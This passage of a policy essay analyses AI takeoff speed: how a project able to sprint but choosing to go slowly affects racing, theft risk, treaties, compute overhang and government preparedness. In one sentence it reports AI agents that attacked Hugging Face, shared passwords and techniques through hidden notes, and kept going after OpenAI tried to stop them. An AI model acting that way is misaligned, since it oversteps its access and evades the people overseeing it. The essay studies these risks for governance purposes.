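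A's slow pace gives competitors time. By month 6, B has human-level AI and A has covered only a sixth of the distance to overwhelming superiority. But until B can also take off fast, A can pull away whenever it chooses. So for much of the time, a world with several projects of similar strength would stay balanced only because A chose not to speed up.

Governments race because of both what they think a rival could do and what they expect it to do. In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that America couldn't pause because China wouldn't, and that if China pulled ahead, "nothing else matters" (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026)). If a Chinese project were visibly going slowly, his first reason would no longer hold, but his second still would if the project could pull ahead within a few months.

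How much the ability matters also depends on trust. Clark summarises *Racing to Ruin*, a model of two firms whose race may end in a disaster for both. Each firm would prefer to stop only after confirming that the other has. If the firms have little trust in each other, they race until the disaster happens. With moderate trust, they might stop at once or never. Better monitoring can at first make things worse, because a firm that will soon find out whether its rival has stopped has more reason to wait.

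The danger from a single theft depends more directly on ability. With similar chips, a thief who stole the model of a project that needs 36 months would also need about 36 months, while a thief with A's model could finish in 3, before outsiders could respond. A new chief executive or defence minister who reversed A's policy could move just as fast. The attack on Hugging Face is a small example of how quickly events can depart from a company's plans. According to Clark, the agents shared passwords and techniques through notes in OpenAI's software storage, and continued after OpenAI first tried to stop them.

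The next table sorts the conclusions that people usually draw from a slow takeoff.

| Conclusion | Follows from | Reason in A's case |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers can study the systems that matter | Pace | They have 36 months, if A gives them access and chips |
| The public and lawmakers learn about the danger | Pace | They have three years, if A's work is visible |
| Jobs and prices change gradually | Pace | They respond to the systems that A sells, not to those it could build |
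| Competitors catch up | Pace | B reaches A's starting point in month 6, long before A finishes |
| The balance of power is stable in the meantime | Ability | A could break away at any time until B is ready to sprint too |
| Rivals have little reason to race or attack | Ability, weighted by trust | A could leap, so rivals have to judge whether it will |
| No single theft or change of mind is disastrous | Ability | Whoever controls A's model and enough chips could finish in 3 months |
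| Governments can wait for clear signs before acting | Ability | Once a sprint starts, they are two months too late |
| Safety researchers need not prepare for a fast takeoff | Ability | A slow plan can turn into a sprint |

### Removing the ability and restraining its use

A policy to slow takeoff may either make a fast takeoff impossible or persuade or compel a project capable of one to go slowly. The second kind of policy secures the benefits of a slow pace, but the conclusions that follow from ability still hold unless the project loses that ability or outsiders learn to respond faster.

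Cotton-Barratt and Ord discuss removing the ability to take off fast by building neuromorphic AI, which imitates the brain. People worried about AI safety had argued against it because it would be hard to understand and control. Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested that it might be the better choice, because an AI that is hard to understand might also be worse at improving itself quickly. Recent experience gives this idea little support. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that today's AI is "grown more than designed" and that nobody can fully describe how it works, yet he strongly expects that progress could continue at its current speed until AI improves itself. An AI can test thousands of new designs without understanding why the best ones work.

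The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would limit the ability to take off fast more directly, by restricting AI that can do much of the work of AI development. Such AI could find algorithms that make up for a shortage of chips. The treaty would probably fail, though, if someone found a very different way to build advanced AI that needed far less computing power. Foreclosure guarantees, by contrast, remove only the ability to trample on others.

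Some arrangements fall in between. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes proposals in which countries hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. Each country would keep its chips, but none could speed ahead alone. Most proposals also expect the limits to end eventually, because permanent ones would give up too many of AI's benefits. Countries that had only locked their data centres could restart quickly, while those that had dismantled their chip factories would need years.

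Restraint is easier to start than removing the ability to take off fast, because a leader can slow down and use up its lead without anyone's agreement. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, writes that a cautious project can also drop out of the race and work on safety for everyone's benefit. The other projects remain as dangerous as before, though. Collective restraint can cover every project, but Carlsmith worries that it would concentrate power in whoever runs it.

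He also supports "building the brakes", which means preparing to slow down without yet doing so. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government for help with this (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked for the tools to pace AI development, not for a pause now, in a statement reprinted in Clark's *Import AI 467*. Good brakes would leave A's ability in place but cut the time that outsiders need to respond. If that time fell from five months to two, A could no longer finish before outsiders could stop it.

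One country's restraint can increase the danger if its rival keeps going. In Gan's model of a leader and a racing follower, a monthly limit on risk makes the leader's development safer but raises the worldwide chance of a catastrophe. The limit slows the leader mostly near the end, when the follower can catch up and build very capable systems of its own. Rules that reserve a share of the leader's chips for customers and safety research spread the delay more evenly over time.

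### The case for starting sooner

Some people think that the best way to get a gradual takeoff is to reach human-level AI early. In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* said that a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe, and that developers might have to slow down together at critical moments. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that an early arrival would help because he expected easier coordination while the field was young and a smaller overhang. Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* explains that the overhang grows the longer human-level AI takes, because chips get cheaper and more plentiful and a developer could then use them all at once.

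The argument also holds only if a month during takeoff is worth more than a month beforehand. In a 2023 LessWrong discussion, one commenter guessed that better algorithms and better hardware contribute about equally to progress, so that a pause would gain about six months now and lose three later. The pause would then be worthwhile unless a month during takeoff is worth more than two months beforehand. Another commenter thought alignment research during takeoff was worth ten times as much per month as research before it, which would make the pause a net loss.

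A is already in takeoff, so the months it gains by holding back are the valuable kind. The argument therefore seems to favour a project like A, which reaches takeoff early and then goes slowly. But going slowly also creates an overhang, which grows as A adds chips, so anyone who fears overhang has a reason to want A to go faster.

Gan suggests a safer use for the extra chips. In his scenario computing power quadruples in a year, so a developer that starts a year late can follow its original full-speed path with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and give the rest to safety research. A developer that first used all its computing power for safety and then followed this plan would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, even if safety research were only just productive enough for the plan to work. Customers would lose about 13% of the value they would otherwise have had over five years.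 But the developer would have to leave the extra speed unused throughout, so the plan relies on restraint as much as A's does.

Critics of the overhang argument have doubted that pauses produce sudden leaps. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reviewed several hundred graphs of technological progress and found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which barely moved between 1939 and 1963, while engineers were developing jet engines for military aircraft. After a jet-powered car broke the record, speeds rose very fast for two years but didn't quite return to the old trend.

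The researcher offers several explanations. Governments rarely lift a ban completely. In 1975, for example, strict rules replaced a temporary ban on experiments with recombinant DNA. Investors and talented people leave a field that a government has paused. Chipmakers would also have less reason to improve their chips if AI companies bought fewer of them. A reply on the AI Impacts blog argues that AI may be different because its bottleneck could be computing power, which keeps getting cheaper during a pause.

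None of the researcher's explanations fits A very well. Nobody has banned its work, its staff and investors have no reason to leave, and its customers keep paying for more chips. The jet car is a better comparison because its engines improved for other purposes while nobody was trying to break the record. The historical evidence is therefore more reassuring about government bans than about a project that chooses to wait.

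Forethought raises a different objection, that a later takeoff would probably be slower. AI will probably be able to run the software loop by itself before it can run the slower chip loops, so an early takeoff is more likely to depend on software alone. If progress turns out to be difficult and expensive, human-level AI would arrive later and progress after it would also be slower. But waiting could change who gets ahead. One of the note's two estimates gives China a 10% chance of a decisive strategic advantage if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, and 50% if that happens by 2045.

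Obsolete also noted that in early 2024 Altman was reportedly seeking up to $7 trillion to make more chips, which would increase the overhang he had warned about. That calls his consistency into question, but the argument could still be right. In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter objected that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology and companies cannot simply choose a slow one. The technology does set the maximum speed, but a company can choose to go more slowly.

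### What to prepare for

Imagine an official in a government that has no AI project of its own and needs five months to respond to a sprint. If A is already sprinting, nothing she starts now will be ready in time. She can use only what already exists, such as legal powers to shut down data centres, tested safety methods, and people who know how to apply both. So if she expects a sprint, she should put these in place before it starts.

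If A needs 36 months and cannot go faster, she has time for ordinary legislation and long research programmes, and she can wait for better evidence before doing anything drastic. But her response has to be ready by about month 31, because after that A could finish before an unprepared government acted.

If A is holding back, she needs both plans. She can use the slow years for research and public debate, and press A to show outsiders what it is learning. Meanwhile, she has to cut her response time from five months to less than three, then to less than two after a year and less than one after two years. If A keeps adding chips, she has to cut it even faster. Clark lists proposals from the think tank IFP that would help, including more transparency about automated AI research, better technology for verifying agreements, and more expertise within government. IFP also wants to extend America's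 lead, which would give a cautious American project more time but make its unused ability more alarming to other countries.

She will often not know whether A is holding back or unable to go faster. Preparing for a sprint that A could never have made wastes some money, but wrongly assuming that A cannot sprint makes her two months too late at the start, and later still if A speeds up after a year or two. So she should prepare with measures that do not threaten A, such as faster decisions and better monitoring. Plans for sabotage are riskier, because if A discovered them, it might shut out inspectors or start the sprint she was trying to prevent.
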